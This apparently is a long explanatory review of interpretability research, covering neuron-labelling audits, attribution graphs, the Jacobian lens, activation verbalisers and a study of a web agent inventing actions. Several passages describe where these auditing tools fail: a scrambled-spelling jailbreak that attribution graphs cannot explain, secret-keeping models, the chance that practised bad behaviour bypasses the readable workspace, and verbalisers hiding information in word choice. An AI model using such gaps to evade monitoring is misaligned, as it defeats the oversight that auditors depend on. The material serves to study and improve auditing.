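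He doesn't claim that this explains every confusing neuron. In passages that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes at length, Cammarata also blames poor tools, poor explanations and networks that learned poorly, and he still counts superposition as a possible cause. In one frontier model he found a neuron that mostly responded to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses that looked like random characters. When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them, so the neuron had been following a consistent pattern that he had missed.

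A determined observer can find a pattern in almost anything. To illustrate Cammarata's idea, Hyperdimensional invents a neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, all of which Italy produces. But Italy produces many things, and other countries also produce all four. A unifying theme is useful only if it predicts which new inputs will activate the neuron and which won't. Recursive generalization also predicts that the meanings appear one after another during training, each linked to an earlier one. Researchers could check this on models such as Pythia, whose developers published copies saved throughout training.

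Cammarata has also stopped thinking of neurons as nouns, such as "car" or "curve". He now compares them to control flow, the part of a program that determines which instructions run next, and asks what each neuron lets through and what it blocks. This is a claim about what neurons do, so testing it would take ablation or steering.

### From 1.7 per cent to 90 per cent

The essay's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of its neuron poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

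A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activation range. In GPT-2 XL the distinction hardly matters, because the activation function never goes far below zero. Qwen3's MLP multiplies two numbers to get each neuron's activation, and the product can be strongly negative. When it is, the neuron pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction, often in response to a different kind of input. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, so it has about 3.3 million poles. The unexplained 2 to 4 per cent would be about 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

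Mowshowitz warns that the 90 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 1.7 per cent from OpenAI's 2023 project, though many readers compared them. The details support him, because the earlier figure comes from a strict numerical test. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* explains that GPT-4's descriptions captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons. Cammarata has re-examined a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, and according to Hindustan Times he now thinks about 70 per cent have one main meaning.

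| Audit | Unit | What counts as a success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neuron | The description predicts more than half of the variation in activation | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neuron | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Pole | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

The middle row is the most informative because it covers the same model as the first. Sampling error on 500 neurons is only about four percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the rise. The rise therefore comes from some combination of better tools and an easier test. For example, a neuron whose main meaning accounted for 40 per cent of its variation would fail the test used in the first row but could pass the one used in the second. Separating the two causes would require applying the 2023 scoring method to the new descriptions, using text that wasn't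 used to write them.

Counting poles instead of neurons raises the last figure further. If 90 per cent of poles have one main job, then both poles do in 80 to 90 per cent of neurons. Many of those neurons would still have two different jobs, one at each pole, and the 2023 project would have had to cover both with a single description. HeadTopics notes that the percentages also depend on where the audit sets its thresholds. Cammarata reports similar results on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, but the essay leaves the details of this and the other language-model experiments to a technical companion paper.

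Transluce, a non-profit research lab, had labelled neurons on this scale two years before Cammarata's essay. In 2024 it released descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized model, with separate descriptions for the positive and negative ends of each neuron's activation range. Its system collected several candidate descriptions for each end, scored them much as OpenAI had, and kept the best. Transluce reported that its descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on this automatic measure. Cammarata's new claim is that most such labels can be short and nearly complete.

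A test of what neurons do gives a much lower number. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looked for small groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that support a common computation, without choosing the behaviours in advance. It found thousands of groups, for tasks from grammatical agreement to copying and arithmetic. On 10.3 per cent of new prompts, a group of at most 128 of a layer's 14,336 neurons was both necessary and sufficient within at least one layer. Groups this small support Cammarata's view that neurons are sensible units for some behaviours, but on the other prompts the method found none that passed. This result doesn't conflict with Cammarata's 90 per cent, which measures something different, but the gap suggests that labelling neurons still leaves much of a model's behaviour unexplained.

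### Reactions to the essay

The most enthusiastic reactions came from people who don't work on interpretability. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that the day might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. A commentator quoted by Mowshowitz said that interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, seemed to think the work was merely fine.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he thinks that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) helps to show what is at stake in this disagreement. It identifies five criteria that researchers use for a unit with a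 single meaning:

- The unit is active on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description captures its behaviour.
- It plays one causal role in the model's computation.
- Nobody can split it into smaller components.

A unit can meet some of these criteria and fail others. The "iy" neuron arguably responds to a coherent set of inputs, if one knows the history, but it fails the last criterion because "iy" and "do it yourself" are easy to separate. Cammarata in effect rejects that criterion. He would treat a neuron's two or three meanings as a group, since the network itself puts them together. That seems reasonable for someone who wants to learn how the network organises information, but an auditor who wants to know why the neuron was active on a given prompt still has to work out which meaning applied.

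Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that people may understand part of what a neuron does without being sure they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects could contribute to something dangerous when combined with another neuron whose label looks just as harmless. HeadTopics reports a related objection, that researchers also have to explain how neurons connect into circuits. Cammarata agrees that the connections matter, and he expects them to help. He compares a network to a crossword, where each answer constrains its neighbours, and argues that mapping all of it may be easier than searching for one concept such as deception. This is the most ambitious part of the essay and has the least evidence. He calls it highly speculative, and Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) notes that he presents the whole theory as a working hypothesis.

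IBTimes UK reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, responded with a parable and didn't accept the essay's conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks Yudkowsky is slightly less pessimistic than before. Mowshowitz himself thinks the essay is good work that makes some tasks look easier, but doesn't show that interpretability will soon be solved.

Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells interpretability, investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, and it lists among its projects a system that detects personal information for the Japanese company Rakuten. This is a reason for outsiders to repeat the audit, though not evidence that it is wrong. They can do so because anyone can download Qwen3-32B. As a control, they should also mix passages from two unrelated neurons and measure how often the same judges still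 find one main job.

### Clean neurons and crowded activations

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition could still be common elsewhere in the network. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* treats superposition and neuron polysemanticity as separate questions. In Qwen3-32B, each layer's 25,600 neurons write to a residual stream of only 5,120 numbers, so the directions they write would have to overlap even if each neuron had a single, clear meaning.

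MIT physicists Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore have measured such overlap directly in the output layers of open models with 100 million to 70 billion parameters, as The Decoder reports in *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*. Every token in the vocabulary had its own arrow, the arrows overlapped, and the overlap was inversely proportional to the model's width, as the physicists' theory predicted. This is good evidence of crowding where the model chooses its next token, but it doesn't show that single neurons mix unrelated concepts.

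*Sparse Transformer* (2026) set up a way to study whether crowding can also make neurons polysemantic. The experiment used a layer of 8,192 neurons, few of them active at once, from a model trained on ordinary text, and trained a layer of 1,024 neurons to copy what it did. The copy was close, with a normalised error of 0.078. A small layer can thus closely reproduce what a layer eight times its size does, as the superposition hypothesis requires, and researchers can compare each neuron in the copy with the known originals.

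Goodfire's work on curves and Cammarata's essay may therefore both be right. Balsam already regards MLPs as fairly tractable, and expects to need different tools for the residual stream and attention. But if both are right, the 90 per cent covers only one part of the model, and excludes the attention heads and the curved structures that many neurons form together.

### What 90 per cent implies for a mechanism

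Suppose that auditors really do understand 90 per cent of a model's parts, and that the behaviour they care about depends on 20 of them. On average they will understand 18. If each part's chance of being understood is independent of the others', the probability that they understand all 20 is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

They would have a complete account of only about one such mechanism in eight. The result changes quickly with both numbers.

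| Share of parts understood | 5 parts in the mechanism | 20 parts | 100 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Auditors would need to understand about 99.5 per cent of the model's parts to have a 90 per cent chance of understanding every part of a 20-part mechanism. If poles with two related jobs in Cammarata's audit also count as understood, only 2 to 4 per cent remains unexplained, and the chance of understanding all 20 parts rises to between 44 and 67 per cent.

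The assumption of independence is probably false. If 90 per cent of a model's parts are understood and the rest cluster in a few mechanisms, auditors could have a complete account of up to 90 per cent of mechanisms and almost no account of the others. If instead every mechanism contains one or two parts that nobody understands, they might not have a complete account of any. Only tracing actual mechanisms can show which case is closer to the truth.

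Some gaps also matter more than others. If two parts out of 20 are unexplained, both may be trivial, or one may determine whether the behaviour happens at all. Labels on the parts that count as understood can also mislead. A neuron with one main function and a minor one might contribute to a mechanism only through the minor one, and an auditor who trusted its label would misjudge its role.

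## How far can a model's computation be traced or read out?

Even perfect labels for a model's parts wouldn't show how those parts work together to produce an answer. Researchers study this in two ways. Tracing follows the computation step by step from the prompt to the output. Reading out describes what the model's activations contain at one point, but not how they came about. Tracing explains more, but it takes far more work for each answer.

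### Building an attribution graph

Because MLP blocks are nonlinear, researchers can't simply divide a block's output into contributions from each of its inputs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training a substitute for the blocks. They tried the method on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

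The substitute is called a transcoder. It resembles an SAE, but an SAE rewrites the activations at one place, whereas a transcoder takes what goes into an MLP block and predicts what comes out. In Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all the layers so far:

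ŷ_ℓ = W₁→ℓ a₁ + W₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Wℓ→ℓ aℓ

Here a₁ is the list of feature strengths at layer 1, and W₁→ℓ holds the directions that those features write at layer ℓ. As with an SAE, training penalises both prediction error and having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token on average.

Features in a cross-layer transcoder write to several layers because models often strengthen the same signal repeatedly. With a separate transcoder for each layer, a graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer.

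Replacing all the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The team tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, to exclude easy tokens. Because the two models disagree so often, the replacement is a poor guide to the original, and the team makes two corrections for each prompt it studies.

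First, it adds error nodes, each containing the difference between an MLP block's real output and the transcoder's prediction. Adding these differences back makes the replacement model's output exactly match the original's on that prompt, however bad the transcoder is. The error nodes have no labels or inputs, so the explanation stops at them.

Second, the team freezes the attention patterns by recording how much each attention head drew from each token in the original run and holding those amounts fixed, along with the rescaling factors. The remaining connections between features are then linear. Each feature contributes its own strength times a fixed weight to another feature, and these contributions add up to the receiving feature's total input.

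In the Dallas example, a feature for Texas might receive 2.0 from features for Dallas, 0.5 from a feature for the word "state" and 0.5 from error nodes. The graph would then explain five-sixths of the Texas feature's input. Haiku's graph had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin as well as the route through Texas, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised association.

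An unpruned graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. The team scores each node by its total influence on the output, direct and indirect, and removes the weakest. On one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes accounted for 87 per cent of the important inputs. Cutting it to 55 nodes, the default setting, left 70 per cent, and cutting it to 27 left 58 per cent. The team then groups similar features by hand, such as three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts.

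The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which may reach the same output in a different way. To test it, researchers change features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph's predictions. When Anthropic's team replaced Haiku's Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, since with a memorised link from Dallas to Austin it would still have answered "Austin".

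### How much the graphs leave out

The Dallas graph was one of the successes. According to Knowledge Atlas, an online reference collection with notes on Anthropic's papers, the graphs gave satisfying insight on only about 25 per cent of prompts. These were mostly short prompts with a single answer to explain.

Even a successful graph is incomplete, and the gaps compound with each step. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. Completeness is the share of important nodes' input that comes from tokens and features instead of error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt without meeting an error node. If 80 per cent of every node's input is explained, 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8) is explained over two steps. One of the team's example graphs had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate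 transcoder for each layer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37, about what one would expect over four steps (0.78⁴ = 0.37). Long chains of reasoning should therefore be much harder to trace than short ones, even if the transcoder is equally accurate throughout.

The method fails completely on some prompts. When the team gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software with scrambled capitalization and spelling, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph showed features related to refusal but not what had activated them. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. This failure is a serious weakness for safety work because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text on purpose.

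Freezing attention causes a different kind of failure. Haiku was asked which year the Second World War ended and given three options, of which (B) was 1945. The graph showed that it answered "B" because of a feature marking B as the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the computation of where to attend, which the method holds fixed. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where this made their graphs essentially useless, and say they chose case studies where it mattered less.

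The graphs also contain only active features, although an inactive one can help explain an answer. Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model confidently makes something up about a person, researchers have to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive. They did this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. That works if researchers already suspect which inactive features matter, but tens of millions are inactive on any given prompt.

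### Whether the traces are true

Researchers can check a model's addition thoroughly by running it on every pair of two-digit numbers and seeing exactly what each feature responds to. Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, others estimate the rough size of the sum, and the model combines the results to get 95. When researchers reversed the sign of the features for the 6, the paths for size barely changed, but the answer became 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the 9 should then have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly identified the separate paths, but researchers couldn't reliably use it to predict what would happen when one was disrupted.

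The labels were also less reliable than they looked. From passages of ordinary text, the researchers had concluded that one feature represented sums ending in 5. The full set of additions showed that it represented an earlier step, a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues ask how much worse such mistakes must be for dozens of slightly different features related to refusal, where nobody can list all the possible inputs.

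Across many prompts, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect the team measured by ablation, which makes the graphs useful for deciding what to test. But the replacement model responds to changes differently from the original. One layer after a change, the two models' responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the errors then grew from layer to layer. Larger transcoders made the size of the response even less accurate, so a transcoder that describes the activations better can still give a less accurate account of the mechanism.

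The published interventions are a fairly lenient test as well. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and checked the direction of the result. They kept attention frozen, so the test couldn't reveal effects that pass through attention.

### Tracing through neurons instead

Outsiders can now run the same kind of analysis. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* builds attribution graphs for models that already have trained transcoders, and lets users set features to any value and observe the output. Anthropic has also begun to address frozen attention by attributing it to pairs of features, one at each end of an attention link. This is difficult because there are so many pairs, with 55,225 possible for one link between two tokens that each have 235 active features.

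Transluce instead traced circuits through an open Llama model's own neurons. On a standard test of grammatical agreement, it found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. It also repeated the task of naming a state's capital from one of the state's cities. Small groups of neurons represented steps such as getting from the city to the state, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

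This seems to conflict with Anthropic's results, in which transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on every measure. But the two teams selected neurons differently. Ameisen and colleagues kept those whose activation exceeded a threshold, while Transluce chose them by their estimated effect on the output. Selecting by activation may keep neurons that have little to do with the answer and drop weakly active ones that are essential.

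Using neurons avoids having to train a transcoder. It also removes the MLP error nodes, because the neurons are the model's real parts. The model doesn't have to be built for the purpose, unlike those OpenAI trained to have few connections. But a circuit of a hundred neurons is useful to a person only if the neurons are labelled well, so the dispute over Cammarata's 90 per cent matters here too.

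### Reading a state with the Jacobian lens

Reading out a model's activations is simpler than tracing its computation and avoids many of these difficulties. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, turns the activations at one point into a ranked list of words that they make the model more likely to say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues developed it at Anthropic and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

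A Jacobian is a table of slopes. In this case, it records how much each number in the final residual stream changes when someone slightly changes each number at an earlier layer. The team computes an average table for every layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

The average covers every position t in the text, every position t′ from t onwards, and a thousand prompts. To read an activation h_ℓ, researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's final step, which turns the result into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

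Averaging makes the result readable. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening the model's representation of a spider mainly makes it more likely to say "8". Across a thousand unrelated prompts, the same change has no consistent effect on "8" but tends to make the word "spider" more likely. Averaging therefore recovers the name of the concept instead of its use in one sentence. An older method, the logit lens, skips the multiplication by J_ℓ and applies the final step directly. It gives similar results in the last few layers but becomes unreliable earlier in the network.

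Each word in the vocabulary thus has its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the activations that combine a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variation in activations. It contains little of interest in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers it mostly contains the next word. In between, the lists often include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. While Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for example, 21 rose to the top of the list first, then 42, then 49.

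### Swapping one thought for another

A word could appear on the list without affecting the answer. To test this, the team measured how strongly an activation pointed along two words' directions and swapped the two values, leaving everything else unchanged. In the question about legs, swapping the values for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, swaps like this produced the answer that matched the new word 70 per cent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

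The model seems to identify the animal first and then look up its legs, because swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the numbers. If the direction for "spider" already contained a little of "8", so that swapping the animals just inserted the answer, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

The team also asked whether the J-space matters more than other parts of the activations that represent the same concept. It found each concept's direction without using the J-lens, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. In one test, the model had to choose and name an item from a category, such as a sport. A swap counted as a success if the new item reached the model's top five outputs. In the other test, which used two-step questions, a swap counted only if the new answer ranked first.

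| Test | Variation in the J-space part | Success when swapping the J-space part | Success when swapping the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| Two-step questions | About 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

Most of the remainder's effect came from later layers copying the new concept back into the J-space, not from a second route outside it. When the researchers held the J-space values fixed during the swap, the 28 per cent fell to 6 per cent.

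These results are stronger evidence than a successful probe, because they show that changing a small, readable part of the activations redirects the model's reasoning. But when Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across sixteen kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Success varied by concept, with countries working best and number words worst. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions for number words don't match how it represents those numbers.

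### What a word on the list does and doesn't mean

Most of what a language model does doesn't depend on the J-space. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model said the language was French when asked to name it, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared on the list about as often in every task, so a word's presence there doesn't prove that the model is using it for the task.

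An auditor who sees no sign of a concept in the J-space also can't conclude that the model isn't using it. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it was keeping track of their length. But numbers appeared on the list only when the researchers asked for the line length or the first letter of that number. Gurnee and colleagues accept that well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the J-space in the same way.

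Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position roughly shows which tasks depend on them. The removal hardly affected sentiment classification, grammar judgments or multiple-choice answers, but its heaviest version cut accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less if the model could write out its working. This suggests that a model that can reason in writing needs the J-space less, in which case a reader would have to follow both the written reasoning and the J-space.

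The lists have other limits. The J-lens can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the reader has to connect. A list also doesn't show how concepts relate, so "dog", "bite" and "man" would look the same whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog. Some lists make no sense to anyone. Nobody can yet predict which tasks a model will use the J-space for.

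Outsiders have begun to examine the work. *JLence*, a programmer's reimplementation for Qwen and Gemma models of up to 9 billion parameters, reports Jacobians that match direct measurements to within about 1 to 2 per cent. This confirms that people can compute the lens without Anthropic's code, but it doesn't test the results on Claude. Anthropic also invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory of consciousness behind the paper's title. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they note that the paper was still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* points out that the experiments don't settle whether Claude is conscious, but the J-lens's value for auditing doesn't depend on the answer.

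### Descriptions in full sentences

An activation verbaliser is a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them in ordinary language, so it can express what a list of words can't. In the simplest version, which needs no training, researchers insert an activation into a prompt and ask the model what the activation represents. Barez and colleagues class this with Patchscopes, a family of methods that use a model to explain its own activations. Later methods train the verbaliser, and they differ mainly in where the correct answers used for training come from.

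In LatentQA, researchers give a model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and record its activations as it handles a request. They then train a second copy of the model to answer questions about the instruction from those activations alone, using answers they already know. Activation oracles extend this to a broader mix of tasks, including classifying text and predicting what came before or after a given activation. Some of these oracles have recovered facts that developers trained into a model, including a secret word that the model was not supposed to reveal, even though the oracles had been trained only on activations from the original model, before it learned the secret.

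A natural language autoencoder can be trained without known answers, so researchers can use it on activations whose meaning nobody knows. One model turns an activation into text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text. The two are trained together to make the rebuilt activation match the original closely. A sparse autoencoder works on the same principle but uses a list of feature strengths instead of sentences.

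All of these methods can produce a fluent description of something that isn't in the activations, because a verbaliser has learned from a huge amount of text what a plausible description looks like. Gurnee and colleagues note that such methods require much more compute than the J-lens and carry a greater risk of invented details.

### Telling a true description from a plausible one

One basic check on a verbaliser is to compare it with a model that sees only the original text. If the verbaliser answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and the text-only model answers 70, the score of 80 is weak evidence that the verbaliser can read activations, since most of its answers could be good guesses from the text. Researchers train models to keep secrets because questions about information that doesn't appear in the text are a much better test.

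A verbaliser's correct answer may not reflect what the first model computed. If the activations contain enough of the original text, a capable verbaliser can reconstruct it and infer an answer that the first model never reached. The "dog detector" probe has the same problem, but it is worse here because a language model can infer far more than a simple classifier can. Running the verbaliser on activations from layers too early for the first model to have reached the answer would help to reveal when this happens.

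The quality of a natural language autoencoder's reconstruction gives some reassurance about the description as a whole, but not about each claim in it. Suppose the text reads "a spider, in a question about legs, from a children's book". If the second model doesn't use the detail about the children's book, that detail can be false without making the reconstruction worse. Researchers can test for this by deleting one claim at a time and measuring the change. They should also paraphrase the text before reconstruction. If the match gets much worse even though the meaning is the same, the two models have probably learned to encode information in the choice of words, separately from what the words mean.

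The most convincing test is to change the activations and see whether the description changes to match. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar with a model's reports about itself. They told Sonnet 4.5 that somebody might have planted a thought in its activations, and asked what it noticed. When they started its reply with a claim to have detected one, its most likely answer was "elephant", even though they had planted nothing. The answer was probably not pure invention, because "elephant" was already near the top of the J-lens list while the model was reading the question. When the team planted "lightning" there instead, the model reported lightning.

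The team then disabled the 1 per cent of attention heads that seemed best suited to carrying J-space content between tokens. The rate of correct reports fell from 54 to 9 per cent, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did no harm. So at least some reports depend on the state they describe. However, the researchers could check the reports against what they had planted. An auditor looking for an unknown goal would have to confirm each description another way, for instance by steering the model or searching its training data.

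### One token at a time

Tracing and reading out both work one token at a time, which becomes a bigger limitation as companies use models as agents that act over many steps. An attribution graph explains one output token and takes all earlier text as given, including text the model wrote. If an agent writes 5,000 tokens, a full account would take 5,000 graphs. Even after pruning, a graph often has tens of thousands of connections, so people would need software to examine the total of at least 50 million. A J-lens list takes little enough computation to produce for every token, but 5,000 lists still wouldn't show which earlier thought led to a later action. Part of the causal chain also lies outside the network, in the web pages and programs that respond to what the agent does.

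Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, examined a simple failure of this kind. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, tasks to carry out on live websites and a list of the available actions at each step. Of the 2,071 actions it chose, 32.6 per cent weren't on the list. When it had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's website, for instance, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist, although it could have clicked on "Shop".

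The internal signals were good enough to predict and correct many of these mistakes. A probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, distinguished invented from valid actions with an AUC of 0.80, meaning that given one of each at random, it would rank them correctly 80 per cent of the time. Steering along a probe's direction as the model began to name a page element fixed up to 85 per cent of the invented actions but spoiled 7 per cent of the valid ones. If those rates held for the whole dataset, the share of invented actions would fall from 32.6 to about 10 per cent.

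But the direction depended partly on the list's format. When the researchers switched from JSON, a format for structured data, to a numbered list, the probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. A probe that had found a general signal for "this element isn't on the page" should have stayed accurate after such a small change.

Finding the mechanism was harder still. Aghzal and colleagues adjusted many combinations of attention heads and MLP blocks, and the best one fixed only 8.9 per cent of the invented actions. Disrupting single components made the model produce invalid actions, but these were mostly gibberish, unlike the sensible-sounding search boxes it invented on its own. In a ready-made SAE, the features that best separated invented from valid actions had no obvious connection with the behaviour. Its developers had trained it on ordinary text, which may contain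 little that resembles pursuing a goal on a website.

The agent's history also complicated standard causal tests. The researchers corrupted the list of actions to see whether the model's choice depended on it. In about half of the valid steps, however, the agent had used the same page element before and could recover the element's name from its record of past actions. The same choice could therefore depend on different parts of the prompt at different times. The team also could not easily build matched pairs of prompts like those for Dallas and Houston. When they removed the action the model had chosen, it invented one in only 38 per cent of cases, and after a single step the two runs were on different pages with different histories.

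This was one type of failure in a 7-billion-parameter model, and a larger model or a transcoder trained on agents' activity might give clearer results. Researchers would still need a way to judge the explanations. According to Aghzal and colleagues, no interpretability benchmark yet covers agents, and building one would require known answers about what went wrong over a whole run and which earlier event triggered it.

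## Why do results from small models weaken on large ones?

Researchers could predict many of the web agent's invented actions but couldn't find the mechanism behind them, even though the model has only 7 billion parameters. They have explained some behaviours of much smaller models step by step. Two of these explanations, from 2022 and 2023, became standard examples of success.

### A network that adds on a clock

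In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 makes 7. The network places each number on a circle with 113 positions, like the hours on a clock, and adds by rotating. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), does the same for b, and combines them using a standard identity:

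cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

With the matching identity for the sine, it can give every possible answer c this score:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

With only one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answers score 0.998, which is too close to tell them apart reliably. The network adds up scores from five frequencies, because a wrong answer that nearly matches at one usually misses by more at the others. When the researchers removed everything outside those five frequencies from the scores, the network still got unseen sums right.

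The task has only 12,769 possible questions (113 × 113), so anyone can check the explanation on all of them. But the explanation didn't apply to every network that learned the task. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues found that modest changes to a network's design could lead it to learn a different algorithm.

### Twenty-six heads for one name

The other example is the 2022 circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to" with "Anna". Roughly, some attention heads detect that "Ben" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. This was the first detailed circuit for a natural behaviour in a real language model.

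The circuit was also surprisingly complicated, with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Gao points out in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that each head has 64 channels and that the explanation leaves out the MLP blocks, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a transformer's layers. The circuit's faithfulness score later proved sensitive to the ablation method.

### Chinchilla and after

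In 2023, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at DeepMind tried the same kind of analysis on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 Small. Using multiple-choice questions, they studied only how the model finds the letter of the correct answer after identifying that answer.

The standard tools worked at this size. The team identified a small set of attention heads and MLP blocks that directly affected the output, including heads that attended to the correct letter. The team could also compress what these heads used into a few dimensions without hurting performance, and found signs that the heads tracked an item's position in a list, such as "third option". But this explanation accounted for only part of the heads' behaviour when the team replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, so the team had found the relevant parts of a large model without fully learning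 what they computed.

Later work has widened this gap between locating a circuit and explaining it. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues treated the search for a circuit as an optimisation problem, because earlier methods were either slow or inaccurate. They applied their method to a 13-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's attribution graphs cover a much wider range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the graph for a multiple-choice question about the Second World War couldn't show how Haiku picked the right option. The Chinchilla team had only partly answered a similar question.

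### Rare features

A language model has a great deal of rare knowledge, unlike a network that only does addition. Suppose the model has a billion features, as Amodei guesses. Suppose also that the second most common feature is active half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on, which is roughly the pattern that words follow in text. The 30 million most common features, 3 per cent of the total, would then account for 84 per cent of all activations. Covering 99 per cent of activations would take about 800 million features.

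This is an illustration, since nobody has measured the true distribution, but it shows how a dictionary can reconstruct most of a model's activity while lacking most of its concepts. On a token with 235 active features, about 39 would be missing from the dictionary. In practice, Anthropic's dictionary lacked features for many of the London boroughs. Researchers can look for a rare feature if they know what text will activate it, but an auditor often doesn't know what to look for.

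### Pairs of features

Explaining a computation also requires knowing how features affect one another. A set of n features has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the 30 million features in Haiku's largest transcoder have about 450 trillion.

Computing a number for every pair of features is easier than working out which numbers matter. If each feature's direction has 5,000 entries, comparing every pair takes around 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, which one modern AI chip could do in a few hours. But superposition makes many unrelated features appear weakly connected, and even if only one pair in a million reflected a real step in the computation, researchers would still have 450 million connections to explain. Some steps also depend on three or more features at once.

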